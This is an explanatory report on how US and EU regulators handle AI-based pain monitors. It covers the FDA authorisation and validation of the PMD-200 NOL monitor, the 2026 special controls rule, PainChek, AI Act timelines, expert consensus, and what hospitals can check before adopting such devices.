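US law automatically puts any new kind of device in class III, the most strictly regulated of three risk classes. In June 2021, Medasense asked the FDA to place the PMD-200 in class II through the De Novo classification procedure. The FDA (2026) explains that once it grants such a request, other companies can cite the device as a precedent. They then only have to show that their own product is substantially equivalent to it, so the evidence the FDA accepted for NOL affects what evidence later monitors will need.

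### What the PMD-200 is authorised to do

The authorisation covers assessing changes in nociception in adults under general anaesthesia who are receiving pain relief. Clinicians must use the monitor as a supplement to their own judgement and the patient's other signs. The agency named the device type an "adjunctive pain measurement device", which is misleading because the authorised use covers only nociception.

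The FDA used no existing clinical data to support use in children. The authorisation also leaves out intensive care patients who are sedated but not under general anaesthesia. All the validation data came from operations, although a patient on propofol and fentanyl who does not respond to voice may look much like a surgical patient. American doctors may legally use an authorised device on other patients, but the FDA has not judged whether it works in them.

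### The validation the agency accepted

Medasense used one set of surgical recordings to train the algorithm, a second to verify it and a third to validate it, with no overlap between them. The second and third sets came from adults having major abdominal or gynaecological surgery at hospitals in several countries. To pass, NOL had to meet these criteria:

- an AUROC of 0.85 for distinguishing harmful stimuli from harmless ones or none, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 0.80 or above
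- a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, each with a lower end of at least 75%
- a best threshold within 3 points of 25
- higher average values for the insertion of a breathing tube than for an incision, and higher values for an incision than for harmless events

The public summary gives the result of each of these tests only as "Pass", so readers cannot tell whether sensitivity was 86% or 99%. The results by sex, age, body-mass index and opioid are also all "Pass". Medasense combined the verification and validation sets for these subgroups. Each subgroup was supposed to include at least 40 patients, but the one with the lowest body-mass index had 39.

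A later table in the same document does give values. They come from a retrospective study of 500 adults who had elective surgery in Canada, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States, including patients from the SOLAR and Abdomi-NOL trials. This is a selection:

| Subgroup | Data points | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 483 | 0.97 | 92% | 93% |
| Men | 219 | 0.96 | 90% | 91% |
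| Under 65 | 476 | 0.96 | 90% | 94% |
| Over 65 | 217 | 0.95 | 91% | 93% |
| Body-mass index of 30 or more | 162 | 0.98 | 90% | 97% |
| Remifentanil | 265 | 0.97 | 92% | 92% |
| Fentanyl | 395 | 0.96 | 94% | 90% |
| Severe systemic disease (ASA III) | 91 | 0.97 | 92% | 94% |

These results are strong and consistent, with no confidence limit for sensitivity or specificity below 81% in any subgroup. The FDA says the other two sets were separate from the training data, but does not say this about these recordings. The table also contains mistakes. It lists one body-mass category twice, and the rows for the three anaesthetics repeat the number of data points where a performance score should be.

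The sickest group in the table is ASA class III, on the scale anaesthetists use to grade patients' health before surgery. Many intensive care patients would be in class IV, meaning their illness constantly threatens their life. The table also has no breakdown by race, ethnicity or skin tone.

These figures all come from unconscious patients and use the stimulus as the reference standard, so they do not show how often NOL would detect felt pain.

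### Excluded patients and the agency's view of the risks

Abdomi-NOL, one of the two trials behind the authorisation, excluded people with an irregular heart rhythm or a disorder of the central nervous system. It also excluded people tolerant to opioids, defined as those who had taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week. A fentanyl patch delivering 25 micrograms an hour met this threshold, and many patients on long infusions in intensive care receive more than that.

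The agency says an inaccurate reading could lead to underdosing or overdosing. It links too little pain relief to high blood pressure, a fast pulse and pain that may persist after surgery, and too much to slow breathing, low blood pressure and a slow pulse. The only harm it attributes to the device itself in clinical studies is three cases of minor pressure marks on a finger.

The FDA concluded that the benefits probably outweigh these risks, partly because NOL is relative to each patient's own data and partly because anaesthetists also watch blood pressure, heart rate and signs such as tears. It added that the patient is always under direct observation. This is true in an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist can see the incision that made the number rise. An intensive care nurse may be looking after another patient when NOL reaches 40, and may not know what caused the rise.

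Medasense tested whether users could operate the monitor and interpret its display. In the American test, 15 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists received brief training, waited 45 minutes and then completed a series of tasks without use errors. These results may not apply to intensive care nurses, who have different training and more distractions.

The public summary refers readers to the product's labelling for the complete list of warnings, precautions and contraindications.

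### The rule of 1 June 2026

The FDA can set requirements, called special controls, for each type of class II device. The controls for pain monitors used in anaesthesia have applied since the 2023 decision, and on 1 June 2026 the FDA added them to federal regulations as 21 CFR 868.2200. The definition of these monitors includes software-only devices, so it could cover a program that uses signals from a hospital's existing monitors, provided the program is for patients under general anaesthesia.

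The order names two ways in which such a device could lead to delayed or incorrect treatment: its output may be wrong because of a software fault or algorithm error, or staff may misinterpret the output or rely on it too much. To reduce these risks, the FDA requires manufacturers to:

- compare the output with a reference method, using data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use
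- validate any machine-learning algorithm on data separate from its training data
- evaluate which types of pain the device covers, such as pain from internal organs or damaged nerves
- show that the device recognises poor signals and can handle noisy or missing data
- justify the decision threshold
- assess usability, to reduce the risk that staff misinterpret the output
- describe on the label the people tested, the drugs they received and any groups by age, sex, race or ethnicity in which performance may differ
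- warn about conditions and treatments that could mask pain or make readings inaccurate

The requirement on types of pain is useful because a monitor validated only on pain from incisions might miss deep pain that slows the pulse, such as pain from a swollen bowel.

The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. It refers only to "the required accuracy", and the 85% figures were criteria for the PMD-200. The rule does not require the reference method to be self-report, which would be impossible during general anaesthesia. It also does not require validation at a hospital that contributed no training data, so separate recordings from the same hospital could satisfy the wording, although prediction models often lose accuracy when used at a new site.

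### PainChek and the patients between the two classes

On 6 October 2025, the FDA authorised PainChek Adult, an app for assessing pain in people with dementia, and created a new class II device type for it, "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults". The order, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *PainChek (PainChek Adult)* (2025), limits the software to adjunctive use.

PainChek analyses the patient's face through a phone's camera, and the user answers questions about the patient's voice, movement and behaviour. It does not use vital signs, so it is closer to an automated behavioural scale than to NOL.

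| | Monitors like the PMD-200 | Software like PainChek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients covered by the device type | Under general anaesthesia | Conscious adults who cannot communicate their pain |
| Authorised use of the first device | Adults under general anaesthesia | Non-verbal people with moderate to severe dementia in nursing homes |
| Inputs | Physiological sensors | Observed signs of pain |
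| Required comparison | A reference method | A relevant clinical reference standard, with repeat tests for reliability |

The PainChek order is more explicit about the two kinds of error. It lists falsely high scores that lead to inappropriate treatment and falsely low scores that leave pain untreated, whether the software or the user causes them. The label must also describe the patients whose data the developers used to build the algorithm, whereas the nociception rule requires a description only of patients in the validation study. This lets a hospital check whether the training data included people like its own patients.

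Neither device type clearly covers a deeply sedated patient in intensive care, who is unconscious but not under general anaesthesia. To sell a pain monitor for these patients, a company would probably need a new FDA decision, supported by evidence from intensive care. An awake ventilated patient who cannot communicate might fit the PainChek type, but PainChek itself is authorised only for people with dementia in nursing homes.

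### The European position in December 2026

In the European Union, a pain monitor must comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is normally class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs this kind of independent assessment. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that AI-enabled medical devices remain high-risk after this year's amendments. Most pain software based on machine learning would therefore be high-risk. Its developers will have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, human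 oversight and accuracy.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and in August 2027 for medical devices, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

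Existing products may avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements for much longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new pain monitor in 2030 that never had to meet them, though the monitor would still have to comply with medical device law.

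The European Union already requires hospitals that use AI to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of it, but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. It also lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. This could help them test whether a finger sensor performs worse in some groups.

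EU medical device law may soon change as well. A proposal of 16 December 2025 is intended to simplify it and reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the original proposal, but the reform is not yet law.

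Industry and doctors want different outcomes. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, objects to parallel requirements under the two laws and hopes the reform will resolve the overlap. The European doctors' organisation CPME (2026) argued in March that the AI Act's existing regime should continue to apply to medical devices. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Fewer checks would be especially concerning for pain monitors, because a nurse can rarely tell from a sedated patient that a reading is wrong.

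### What experts agreed on in 2025

Professional bodies have no binding standard for pain software. The intensive care guideline advises staff to use vital signs only as a cue for further assessment, which would also be a sensible limit for software based on them. The closest thing to specific professional guidance is *Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment*, a mainly Italian project by Cascella, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 628 healthcare professionals, then asked 26 pain experts to rate ten statements. A statement reached consensus if at least 75% agreed or completely agreed with it.

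| Statement, shortened | Experts agreeing (of 26) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients must know that AI is in use and what its limits are | 25 | 96.2% |
| Clinical use must include training | 25 | 96.2% |
| Research users must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and carry out audits | 24 | 92.3% |
| Developers must validate systems internally and externally, and update them | 24 | 92.3% |
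| Development must involve several disciplines and address privacy, ethics and regulation | 23 | 88.5% |
| Systems should combine body signals, face, speech and clinical data | 22 | 84.6% |
| Real-time monitoring benefits staff and patients | 20 | 76.9% |
| Systems must grade pain as well as detect it | 20 | 76.9% |
| AI can be applied effectively in acute and chronic pain | 19 | 73.1% (no consensus) |
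| AI can help improve treatment | 19 | 73.1% (no consensus) |

The organisers revised the last two statements for a second round, but each still fell one vote short. The difference between them and the two statements with 20 votes is negligible. The experts agreed much more strongly about precautions than about benefits, which is reasonable given the trial results.

The professionals in the survey were more optimistic. The benefit they rated highest was preventing patients with limited communication from getting too much or too little pain relief, and 65% would use automatic assessment. But nearly 98% of them were European. Cascella and colleagues also recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and professional networks and could not calculate a response rate, so people already interested in the technology may be overrepresented.

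Two of the agreed statements would be hard to satisfy in intensive care. Staff cannot explain the software to a deeply sedated patient, so they would have to explain it to the family, or to the patient beforehand if surgery is planned. Laboratory models are also much worse at grading pain than at detecting strong pain, so a display that showed "6 out of 10" because experts had asked for grades could create false confidence.

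### What a hospital should check before use

A hospital would first have to check whether a device's authorised use covers the patients it has in mind. The PMD-200's American authorisation would cover an intensive care patient during an operation under general anaesthesia, but not while he was sedated on the ward. In Europe, the hospital should check the manufacturer's instructions for the intended purpose, which may differ from the American one.

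A hospital should obtain the monitor's full labelling and compare the warnings with its patients' conditions and drug charts. If the label warns against use in patients who are on vasopressors or have an irregular heart rhythm, and half the unit's patients fall into those groups, the monitor will be of little use there. The hospital also needs to know what the screen shows when the signal fails. A blank display is safer than one that still shows the last number, which a nurse could mistake for a current reading.

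If the public documents give only "Pass", the hospital can ask the manufacturer for the values, their confidence intervals and the reference standard. For software trained on hospital records, it should also ask whether any patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and whether anyone has tested the model at another hospital.

A local test in patients who can report their pain is also worthwhile. If the monitor detects about 85% of painful episodes, the hospital would need to test it on roughly 70 painful episodes to be reasonably sure that sensitivity is above 75%, the lower limit in the PMD-200 criteria. It would also need painless episodes to estimate the false alarm rate. A poor result would be a strong reason not to buy the monitor, though a good result would not establish that it works in sedated patients.

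Staff need training in how to attach the probe and what to do after an alarm. Cascella expects the first systems in routine use to prompt staff to reassess the patient or give pain relief before a procedure. The hospital should decide which response an alarm should prompt, because giving a drug after a false alarm does more harm than an unnecessary assessment.

The hospital should also log the readings, the treatment that followed and the software version. An update can change the algorithm or its threshold, so staff should repeat the local test after any update that affects the score.
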